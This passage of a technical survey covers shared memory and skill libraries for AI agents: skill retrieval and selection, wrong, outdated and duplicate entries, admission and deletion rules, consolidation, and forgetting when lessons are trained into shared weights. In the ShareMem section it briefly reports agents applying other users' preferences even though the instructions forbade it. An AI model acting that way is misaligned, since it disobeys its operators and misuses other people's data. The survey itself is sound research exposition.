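| 200 | 1.85m | 1.06m | 1.36m | 32.5 | 21.2 | 32.1 |
| 500 | 1.93m | 1.10m | 1.16m | 26.0 | 20.7 | 31.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.19m | 1.24m | 1.38m | 27.4 | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| 2,000 | 5.84m | 1.11m | 1.14m | 26.7 | 23.8 | 31.3 |

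Loading every skill used 1.93 million tokens per task with 500 skills and 5.84 million with 2,000, or about 2,600 more for each extra skill. Both kinds of retrieval used between about 1.1 and 1.4 million at every size, most of it presumably for the task itself. These totals include cached text that the model has already processed, which providers usually charge less for, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens. The relative difference in tokens was much greater on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where the work itself is short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 1.52 million tokens per task with every skill loaded and 27,000 with Graph-of-Skills, and its success rate rose from 89.3% to 97.9%.

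Using fewer tokens didn't always save time. With 1,000 skills, GPT-5.2 Codex took 716 seconds per task with Graph-of-Skills and 687 with all the skills loaded. The search itself takes milliseconds, so the delay probably comes from the extra steps the agent takes to call the search and work through the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was faster with retrieval, taking 365 seconds instead of 466.

Similarity search saved the most tokens but scored below full loading at every library size. Liu and colleagues blame missing prerequisites. A request to analyse an earthquake recording resembles the skill for seismic analysis, but not the skill that converts the file into a format the analysis can read. Their system therefore links skills whose outputs other skills use as inputs. It begins with scores p for how well each skill matches the request, then repeats the update

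s ← αp + (1 − α)Tᵀs

Here s holds the current scores, T passes each skill's score along its links, and α is the weight given to the original matches in each round. Because the links also run backwards, from a skill to the ones that supply its inputs, the file converter can get a high score even though it looks nothing like the request.

The direction of the links mattered a great deal. With 1,000 skills, the full system scored 34.4, compared with 29.3 without any links and 25.3 with forward links only. The forward-only version scored lowest because it filled its eight places with skills that come after the one it had already found. Removing the keyword search and the reranking lowered the score to 26.7, a larger drop than from removing the links. Liu and colleagues ran each setting only twice, so small differences between library sizes may be chance, but Graph-of-Skills outscored both alternatives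 at every size from 500 skills upwards.

An October 2026 comparison in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds a step in which a model summarises the search results before answering. The questions come from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, and the store holds facts that a memory program extracted from those conversations. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer.

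| Reading policy | F1 | Tokens read | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 4.63% | 730 | 0.154 s |
| Search | 4.29% | 226 | 0.154 s |
| Search, then summarise | 3.91% | 44 | 0.367 s |

Search reduced the number of tokens the model had to read by about 70%, from 730 to 226, but saved no time because a model reads 730 tokens almost as fast as 226. Summarising reduced the number by 94% but more than doubled the delay, because the model had to write the summary while the user waited.

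The test used only 180 questions from nine conversations, and the stores were tiny. The F1 scores were also so low that none of the three policies can have matched the reference answers well. Summarising scored reliably lower than reading everything, by 0.72 points (95% interval 0.27 to 1.14), but this is weak evidence about stores too large to read in full.

A larger experiment in the same paper, with 1,540 LoCoMo questions and a store of the original conversations, suggests that an agent must read somewhat more text to benefit from a bigger store. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 512 to 2,048 tokens added 0.89 points of F1 when the store kept an eighth of the history and 3.82 points when it kept all of it, because more of what the agent retrieves from a fuller store is worth reading.

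### Choosing among similar skills

Once several plausible entries are in the context, the model has to pick one. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) measured how library size affects this choice. Each library had 5 to 200 invented skills, such as "Calculate Sum" or "Extract Dates", each with a one-line description. The prompt listed all of them along with a task, and the model had to answer with the identifier of one skill. Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, on three random libraries of each size.

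Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 and reached about 20% at 200. Li fitted the curve

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was 92 and γ was 1.72. For GPT-4o they were 84 and 1.56, so the stronger model did no better, though Li notes that the difference may be noise. Li describes the pattern as a phase transition, with accuracy stable up to a critical size and then dropping sharply. The fall is certainly steep, but the fitted curve has no cliff in it. For GPT-4o-mini it gives about 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200.

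Li's second experiment suggests that similarity between skills is the main cause. With 20 clearly different skills, both models were right every time. When the 20 consisted of ten skills and a close competitor for each, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%. The length of the entries made no clear difference. Accuracy followed much the same curve whether Li added 30, 100 or 300 tokens of instructions to each description.

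Some of these errors would be harmless in practice. Li's text describes competitors that perform a different operation, such as an average instead of a sum, but the examples in the appendix are near-synonyms. The options include "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and only "Calculate Sum" counts as correct. A model that recognised the right group and guessed among its three members would score 33%, close to GPT-4o-mini's score.

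The same may be true of the main curve. Li drew the libraries from a pool of 200 skills, made up of 40 categories with five versions each. Suppose a model always finds the right category and then guesses among whichever of its versions are in the library:

| Skills in library | Fitted curve, GPT-4o-mini | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
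| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The two columns are close enough to suggest that the models rarely picked the wrong kind of skill, even among 200. But they couldn't tell apart several versions of the same kind. That is harmless if the versions are interchangeable, but serious if one of them is the outdated call that uses `attendees`.

Li's remedy is hierarchical routing, in which the model first picks a category and then a skill within it. With libraries of 60 to 120 skills, in groups of three, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Grouping similar skills lets the model compare them directly. It also reduces reading, since three levels of eight options cover 512 skills but the model reads only 24 descriptions. However, errors compound across levels. If each choice is right 95% of the time, three in a row are right 86% of the time,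 and the model can't reach the correct skill after choosing the wrong top-level category. The groups in Li's test also matched the tasks by design, while the operator of a real store has to find good categories and keep them up to date.

### Skills that the agent never opens

Li's models had to choose something from the library, but a working agent can also ignore it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *SKILL-USE* that ignoring the library is the more common failure. They collected 79 real skills from public repositories and wrote 177 tasks that call for them. The agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and has to open the file to get the procedure.

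Han and colleagues tested the effect of library size by installing the right skill either alone or with 9, 19 or 29 others chosen at random. Performance dropped between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, then hardly changed up to 30. In most failures, the agent opened no skill. It opened a wrong one in no more than a few per cent of runs, mainly when that skill had a broad description, such as "software-architecture".

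The two studies test different decisions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about where problems begin. Li's tasks name the operation that the model needs, many of the skills are close variants, and "none of these" isn't an allowed answer, so the only possible error is a wrong choice. In Han and colleagues' tests, the agent is busy with a real task that it could attempt unaided, and the other skills, drawn at random from nine fields, rarely resemble the right one. The library sizes also barely overlap, since Han and colleagues stopped at 30 skills, about where accuracy began to fall in Li's main test. Neither study shows how often an agent would open the right skill in a library of thousands with many near-duplicates, which is what a large collective would eventually produce.

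How often an agent opens the right skill can also depend on its software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32% of runs with Claude Code and 65% with OpenAI's Codex, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 97% with either. In a separate test, Han and colleagues put the full text of the skill into the agent's initial instructions. Weaker models then used it much more often, but models that had already been opening it followed it no better. This favours systems like ReasoningBank, which don't leave the search to the agent.

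Pushing agents to open more skills would also lead them to open ones they don't need. On 53 tasks that touched on a skill's topic but didn't need its procedure, the models that used skills best also tended to open them anyway. And when an agent followed less than about half of what a skill required, it completed less of the task than the same model did with no library.

An agent that opens no entries usually believes it already knows what to do. The calendar service is therefore an especially hard case for a store that agents must choose to search, because the service's false confirmations give them no reason to look for a correction.

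## Wrong, outdated and duplicate entries in a growing store

Finding and choosing the right entry in a store is hard even when every entry is correct. In practice, instances also record mistakes, tools change after instances describe them, and many instances record the same thing. These wrong, outdated and duplicate entries can make a store worse than having none.

### Kinds of pollution

Four kinds matter most in a shared store:

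- Wrong entries were never true. An instance might blame `guests` for a failure that was really a network fault, and warn the others not to use it.
- Outdated entries were right once. The advice to use `attendees` worked until the calendar service renamed the field.
- Near-duplicates repeat a lesson in slightly different words. If an instance retrieves five entries and the store holds a dozen versions of the note about `guests`, it may see nothing else about the calendar.
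- Some entries are too narrow to reuse. A note on how to invite two particular colleagues to Thursday's security review buries the general rule in the details of one request.

Someone can also plant false entries, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that these entries spread more easily through shared memory than through separate memories.

A store can be large without being polluted. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, separated the effects of size and pollution using 50 travel-planning cases in which an agent had to follow an update to earlier plans. The researchers added eight entries of one kind to each store and measured how often the agent, which read the top three search results, still followed the update.

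| Added entries | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Eight unrelated | 82% | 66% |
| Eight repeating earlier history | 50% | 38% |
| Eight conflicting with the update | 34% | 40% |

With keyword search, eight unrelated entries made almost no difference, while eight conflicting ones cut success by more than half. The conflicting entries did this by pushing the update out of the top three results in 66% of cases. Whenever the update did appear, the agent followed it. Unrelated entries hurt embedding search more, so growth can reduce success even without repeated or conflicting entries, but repetition and conflict were much more harmful.

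### What happens when an agent keeps everything

Many memory systems save every attempt and rely on search to find the good ones. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents built on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one plans the next few seconds of a car's path (2,000 tasks), and one identifies attacks in network traffic (1,200 tasks). Each retrieves similar past tasks, with their answers, as examples to imitate.

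The researchers compared four rules for adding entries:

- Fixed: the agent keeps its initial 100 or 180 entries and adds none.
- Add all: it saves every attempt.
- Coarse selection: it saves attempts that a language model approves. For the health-records agent, this means only that the model considers the task finished.
- Strict selection: it saves attempts that agree with the known correct answer, closely enough in the case of driving. This stands in for a careful human reviewer.

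| Rule | Health records: accuracy | Entries at end | Driving: success | Entries at end | Network attacks: accuracy | Entries at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.89% | 100 | 40.53% | 180 | 60.25% | 100 |
| Add all | 13.04% | 2,411 | 32.48% | 2,125 | 60.00% | 1,300 |
| Coarse | 31.35% | 1,881 | 37.03% | 1,161 | 60.67% | 1,083 |
| Strict | 38.86% | 1,012 | 50.94% | 1,178 | 63.33% | 860 |

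The health-records and driving agents did worse when they saved everything than when they learned nothing new. None of the rules made much difference to the network agent, and its first three results are too close to rank.

In the driving results, the quality of the entries mattered more than their number. Coarse and strict selection produced stores of nearly the same size, but their success rates differed by 14 points. With coarse selection, the driving agent added about 980 entries although only about 740 of its attempts succeeded, so at least a quarter of the new entries must have been failures. The same calculation shows that more than half of the entries that coarse selection added to the health-records store were wrong. The health-records agent still did far better than with a fixed store, so even a poor filter can be useful. The wrong entries may have done less harm there because that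 agent reads four examples at a time, while the driving agent reads only one.

Strict selection is less practical than its scores suggest because it uses the correct answers, which deployed systems often don't have. Code with good tests is an exception.

### Why errors spread

Xiong and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. A growing store is more likely to contain a close match, so the agent copies stored outputs more closely as the store grows. This helps if the stored outputs are right, but if they are wrong, the agent repeats the error and may save it as a new entry, which can then mislead others.

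The researchers measured the effect by rerunning the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but with correct answers in place of the stored ones. The gap between the ordinary and corrected runs widened over time when the agent saved everything or used coarse selection. The gap narrowed with strict selection, and after about 2,000 tasks the ordinary run was slightly ahead. The driving agent also followed its examples when the researchers switched it to larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

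A simple calculation illustrates the feedback loop. The numbers are invented. Suppose an agent makes an error 10% of the time after reading a good entry and 70% of the time after reading a bad one. If a share b of the entries is bad and the agent reads one at random, its error rate is

e = 0.1(1 − b) + 0.7b = 0.1 + 0.6b

Without a filter, every attempt enters the store, so the bad share settles where b = e. This gives b = 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Now add a filter that stops 80% of wrong entries and no right ones. The bad share settles where

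b = 0.2e / (0.2e + 1 − e)

which becomes 0.48b² − 0.8b + 0.02 = 0 and gives b ≈ 2.5%. The agent's error rate falls from 25% to 11.5%, close to the 10% it would have with a perfect store. The filter stops 80% of wrong entries but cuts the bad share by 90%, because each entry it stops would have led to more errors.

Real stores may not settle at an average like this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran agents that answered questions from a store, wrote their answers back and never deleted anything. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, 3.6% ended in the middle range, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. Nearly all the others ended with a store that was either mostly true or almost entirely false. The models became more likely to copy a falsehood as more of the retrieved records agreed on it, so chance differences in the first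 few steps could decide the outcome. In a test with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, falsehoods took over the store in all 20 runs.

The models copied false facts less often when they already knew the subject. When every retrieved record contained the same false fact, they copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Entries about a tool that has just changed are closer to the least-known facts, since the model can't have learned about the change in training. The exact figures won't apply to other stores, because these agents retrieved records at random, and switching to embedding search changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points.

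A collective can also mistake repetition for confirmation. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that agents relying only on a shared store almost always repeated a false belief if no other entry contradicted it. It also cites earlier research showing that agreement among sources that copy one another is no evidence. If ten instances read a wrong note, act on it and report the same conclusion, the store has ten supporting reports that all rest on one observation. Requiring a second instance to confirm a lesson, as MemCo does, therefore works best if that instance hasn't already read the lesson.

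### Recent tests of growing stores

In October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reported that an agent's memory first raised its benchmark score and later lowered it. The agent processed up to 256 training dialogues with Mem0, a program that extracts memories from conversations. At several points it answered the same 50 questions from IdeaBench, a benchmark of research ideas, with and without its memory. Memory raised the score by 7.1 points after 64 dialogues, but lowered it by 10.4 after 128 and by 13.9 after 256. Pooling these runs with a repetition gave a gain of 3.2 points after 64 dialogues and losses of 10.4 after 128 and 11.6 after 256.

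The store levelled off at 3,858 tokens, less than half its limit of 8,192, so lack of space can't explain the decline. Merging its entries at regular intervals cut it to about 1,800 tokens, but memory still lowered the final score. The experiment doesn't show which entries were responsible, so they may have been wrong or just unsuited to the questions.

Defective skills did less damage in Song, Pu and Zhao's *SkillOps* (2026), which tested libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills on ALFWorld's household tasks. As the libraries grew, the share of defective skills rose from 15% to 90%. These included clones, outdated copies, over-specialised versions and skills whose inputs or outputs didn't match those of the skills around them. The success rate fell from 43.4% to 35.9% for an agent that combined keyword and embedding search, but only from 51.0% to 49.4% for one that had a language model rank the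 skills.

SkillOps, which repairs the library and checks that skills fit together before running them, stayed at about 80%. Its lead of about 30 points is misleading because the other agents ran without the correct arguments for each action. With those arguments, the best of them came within 9 points in the 200-skill library. When seven other agents used a repaired 200-skill library, with no changes to the agents themselves, their success rose by between 0 and 2.9 points. The defects in the larger libraries were synthetic, so they may be easier to detect or ignore than the subtle mistakes agents make in practice.

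Good agents can also keep a store small by writing better entries. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance, and create or revise skills after each task. GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library than the older, weaker GPT-4o and used it more often. GPT-4o accumulated many narrow skills and seldom reused them.

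Even so, a skill library was no better on average than leaving the earlier tasks and feedback in the agent's context. Across two strong models and three fields, the average score was 0.582 with a skill library, 0.585 with the context alone and 0.469 when the agent started each task afresh. Skills helped most when an answer had to match exactly and tended to do worse on open-ended work. A collective still needs something like a library, because one instance can't read another's context.

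### Keeping bad entries out

A bad entry is easiest to deal with before it enters the shared store, because it can't mislead other instances until they read it. *CoMem* (2026) gives each agent a private store and filters what passes from there into the collective one. It also counts how often agents use each entry and how often they succeed with it.

Selective admission keeps out some useful lessons along with the bad ones. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested admission thresholds on web-navigation tasks with agents that started with empty stores. When the share of correct steps an attempt needed for admission rose from 50% to nearly 100%, agents that used only their own experience got about 2.6 percentage points fewer steps right, because they had fewer examples to learn from. Agents that also shared experience did best with a threshold in between.

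A filter also needs some way to tell true entries from false ones. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that checked entries for consistency, and the share of false entries rose to about 99% with every model because the filter favoured entries that agreed with the majority. They also found that the timing of verified records mattered more than their share of the store. The first few steps largely determined which way a store drifted, so an operator should probably check the earliest entries most carefully.

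### Deleting entries that don't help

Some bad entries will pass any filter, but their effects show up once agents use them. Xiong and colleagues deleted an entry after at least five retrievals if the average result on those tasks was below a threshold. These are the changes in percentage points compared with deleting nothing:

| Judge used for admission and deletion | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
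|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | +3.8 | +0.9 | +4.3 |
| Coarse | +0.7 | −3.0 | −7.6 |

Deletion helped even with strict selection, when almost every saved answer was acceptable. Some of these entries resembled the new task but suggested the wrong approach. With the coarse judge, deletion did more harm than good in two of the three cases, because the judge's mistakes removed good entries as well as letting in bad ones.

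A simpler rule deletes entries that agents rarely retrieve. With strict selection, it cut the health-records store from 1,012 entries to 302 without reducing accuracy. But the rule can't distinguish a useless entry from one that describes a rare emergency. Agents sharing a store retrieve each entry more often than a single agent would, so a rare lesson is more likely to prove useful before the rule would delete it.

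Deleting entries by their average result can remove useful ones, because an entry that agents retrieve mainly for difficult tasks may have a poor record even if it improves their chances of success. Comparing results on the same task with and without the entry, as Kim and colleagues did to train their reranker, would correct for this but requires extra attempts.

Outdated entries are particularly hard to remove this way because they built up a good record before the change. Suppose a store used MemCo's cautious score, with its threshold of 0.35, to decide which entries to keep. The advice to use `attendees` might have 200 successes and no failures when the service renames the field. It would then take about 320 failures to bring the score below the threshold, and only failures that someone noticed would count. Counting only recent results would work faster, but it would discard evidence about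 things that haven't changed.

A system can also lower an outdated entry's weight in the search instead of deleting it. *PreCoMem* (2026) does this for facts about a user in long conversations. In one typical run, 64 of the 103 stored entries had almost no weight left after 700 turns. Outdated facts made up at most 1.3% of the top ten search results, even after 1,050 turns in which the user's situation changed three times. The old facts remain available if someone needs the history, but the store keeps growing.

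### Merging entries, and what gets lost

Consolidation merges and rewrites many entries into fewer, more general ones. It can remove near-duplicates and turn narrow notes into reusable rules, which neither admission nor deletion can do. But each rewrite may drop a condition that made the lesson correct. For example, "Use `guests` for the calendar service" might become "use `guests` for participants", which would be wrong for any service that still expects `attendees`.

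Repeatedly rewriting a store can damage it even when the experience behind it is sound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, then had the model update its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After repeated rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the model wrote notes on all the puzzles in a single pass, so the damage came from rewriting the notes piece by piece.

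Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, since some of those successes may have been lucky. In ten runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, the average score fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. Stronger models that managed their own memory showed a similar pattern on another set of puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and dropped to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 40%, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%.

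Zhang and colleagues found three causes. The models merged lessons from unrelated tasks, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or drew general rules from too few kinds of example. Agents that could keep their original records were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate after every round. But a collective can't keep every record forever. One compromise is to consolidate less often and keep the evidence, as dreaming does.

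*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that systems that merge or rewrite aggressively often obscure where their entries came from. In a shared store, this makes it harder to tell whether five instances found something independently or copied it from one another.

### Consolidating across many users

ShareMem, a system by Hu and colleagues, consolidates lessons in two stages before sharing them with other users' agents. After a session, a language model compares what happened with up to five similar entries in that user's own store, then adds, replaces or removes entries there. It also replaces personal details with general descriptions. Only the edits it accepts go on to the second stage, where the model compares each one with up to five similar entries in the shared store and decides separately what to change. Users'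 preferences never enter the shared store. A shared entry might tell an agent to check the user's naming convention, which the agent then looks up in that user's private memory.

The researchers compared this with writing directly from sessions into an editable shared store, and with a store that only adds entries. They used three groups of 20 simulated users on a coding benchmark that scores, out of 100, how well the agent follows each user's instructions.

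| Method | Scores for the three groups | Average | Shared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 69.3, 66.9, 71.7 | 69.3 | 40, 17, 1 |
| Direct writing | 64.4, 66.8, 65.7 | 65.6 | 67, 79, 82 |
| Adding only | 62.7, 65.7, 68.6 | 65.7 | 462, 467, 493 |

Two-stage consolidation scored highest in every group, although its lead in the second group was negligible. The add-only store was about six times as large as the directly written one but did equally well on average, which is further evidence that size alone isn't the problem. The group with the best score ended with a single shared entry. Either that entry was very general, or most of the benefit came from the users' own memories, which the researchers rebuilt for each run. Agents with no shared store averaged 66.4, so sharing through ShareMem added only about three points here.

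Keeping preferences private prevented another form of pollution, in which an entry is right only for its author. When agents could also search other users' preferences, scores on the coding benchmark fell below ShareMem's with all four models tested, from 57.6 to 50.1 in the worst case. Some agents applied another person's preferences even though the entries were labeled with their owner and the instructions forbade using them.

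Sharing helped most when a user's own agent had little relevant experience. On web-navigation tasks, it raised the percentage of correct steps by 4.1 points for users with no experience of the site, by 1.3 when their own history covered about half the tasks, and not at all when it covered nearly all of them. The quality of the contributions also mattered. Replacing correct human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts lowered performance by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 without it. The unshared memories contained only experience from other websites, so their errors had less influence on the task.

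## Forgetting, and undoing a bad lesson, in shared weights

Every lesson trained into shared weights changes the same set of numbers, so training on a new one can damage abilities the model already had, and nobody can simply delete a lesson that turns out to be wrong. In a shared external memory, an old entry can become hard to find as the memory gets crowded, but it stays intact until someone edits or deletes it.

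### Why new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them. It follows from how gradient descent works. A step on new examples moves the weights by −η∇L_new, which changes the loss on an old task by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the old task improves too, but if they point in opposing directions, the old task gets worse. For example, training a model to write `guests` for one calendar service may also make it write `guests` for another that still requires `attendees`.

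General training largely avoids this by mixing many kinds of text, so examples of one task counteract the damage from another. Later training on a narrow set of examples lacks that mix. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which continued fine-tuning weakened models' domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Larger models lost more, within the tested range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Other work in their survey found that part of the loss was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task.

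A long-standing remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses replay in a simplified setting where old and new behaviour compete for probability. In that setting, supervised training on new examples alone eventually removes the old behaviour completely, while mixing in a share λ of old examples preserves a share λ of it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay requires a model to rehearse more and more data as its experience grows.

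### How much knowledge fits in the weights

Some forgetting would be unavoidable if the weights were full. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much weights can hold by training models on invented biographies. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reproduce them. The amount stored levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter in models of many sizes. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

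To store 2 bits per parameter, a model had to see each fact about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, it stored only 1 bit per parameter. When the training data had seven junk tokens for every useful one, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 if a special token marked the useful text. A developer who trains on raw trajectories, most of which contain nothing new, might therefore benefit from marking the ones that do.

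Tests with random text give somewhat higher figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), Tan, Du and Feng measured 3.95 for fine-tuning a whole small model and 2 to 3.4 for LoRA, the most common kind of adapter.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the 2-bit estimate to define a load ratio:

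ρ = I / (κM)

Here I is the information, in bits, that the weights must retain, M is the number of parameters available for it, and κ is the capacity of each parameter. The text of a million attempts contains up to 10 billion bits. That gives a load ratio of 0.005 in a model with a trillion parameters, but about 1,700 in an adapter with 3 million. The first figure understates the load, since general training has already used much of the model's capacity.

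The October paper proposes that interference stays small until ρ passes a critical value that depends on the kind of memory and how it is written to. This remains a hypothesis because existing experiments vary either capacity or load, but not both.

### How many successive edits a model survives

Model editing changes selected weights to alter particular facts, usually without a full training run. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* collects results for this approach and for methods that write to a separate memory module:

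| Method | Where it writes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, one edit at a time | The model's own weights | Performance declines after roughly 100 to 1,000 edits |
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | The model's own weights | Catastrophic forgetting after about 1,400 edits |
| MEMIT, all edits together | The model's own weights | 10,000 facts in one batch |
| Larimar | Separate memory | 1,000 successive writes |
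| WISE | Separate memory | 3,000 successive edits without collapse |
| MEMORYLLM | Separate memory | 650,000 successive updates |

These counts are only roughly comparable. An edit in ROME changes one fact, while an update in MEMORYLLM adds a passage of text. Larimar's 1,000 writes cover just 200 facts, each in five phrasings. MEMORYLLM replaces random parts of its memory as it updates, and its test measures whether recent text survives, so the result doesn't mean that it retains 650,000 lessons. Some of the figures show where a method failed, and others show only how far the researchers tested. The methods also date from 2022 to 2024, so their limits aren't a guide to current models.

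The two MEMIT results are more informative because they come from the same model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Even at 100 bits per fact, 1,400 edits would take up only about 0.001% of its estimated capacity, so the edits can't have filled the model. The damage more likely came from making each edit on top of the last without protecting the earlier ones. For a collective, this favours pooling lessons into one update over writing each lesson into the weights as it arrives.

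### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce interference by giving each lesson its own small group of weights. They replaced one of a model's ordinary layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold a vector of trainable weights. For each token, the model reads only the slots that best match its internal state, 32 for each of four parallel lookups.

Training every slot that a new fact reads still caused forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore score each slot i:

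score(i) = (cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of times the model reads slot i while processing the new batch, and bᵢ is the number of batches, out of B batches of general text, in which it reads that slot. A slot scores highest if the model reads it often for the new material and rarely for general text. For single facts, training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

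The researchers taught 1,000 facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. It fell by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. Sparse memory fine-tuning also gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when they varied the settings of all three methods.

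A later test also found low forgetting, but it did not reproduce the finding of equal learning. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

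| Method | Medical questions | General knowledge | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| All weights | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method preserved almost everything but gained only about half as much on the medical questions. A gentler LoRA run might also have done less damage, since any method can forget less by learning less. The memory layers also had to work alongside the model's original layers, because when they replaced those layers, general knowledge fell by 5 to 8 points for almost no gain in medicine. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers found that the best rule for choosing slots depended on the dataset.

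### Staying close to the old model

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when it can change every weight. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger robot model to pick up a can. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, supervised fine-tuning had damaged earlier abilities far more.

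Their explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions. Reinforcement learning builds on the model's own successful attempts, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whichever solution its examples happen to contain, however unfamiliar. The researchers measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

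KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the old and new models give to an output y. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with handwritten digits, and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose supervised examples that kept the digit model as close as possible to its original behaviour, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the solution that training reaches than on the training method.

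Later studies give this rule mixed support. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though each comparison had only six data points.

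In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found catastrophic forgetting with reinforcement learning too. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and questions about financial charts. They argue that earlier studies understated the problem by using narrow tasks, or old ones the models might have seen in general training.

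They also explain why the KL divergence can mislead. Developers usually measure it on the new task, but forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour has changed on old tasks. For an old task, the researchers prove that

drop in average reward ≤ B √(HD / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on that task. The guarantee is loose. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of just 0.0001 per token still allows a drop of 22 percentage points. Their own method penalises further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It reduced forgetting at three model sizes without any old training data.

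Learning only from the model's own attempts has another limit, which Tan and colleagues showed by planting secret numbers in training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so got no reward. This is useful if the secret is a customer's code, but it also means that reinforcement learning can't teach the name `guests` to a model that never tries it.

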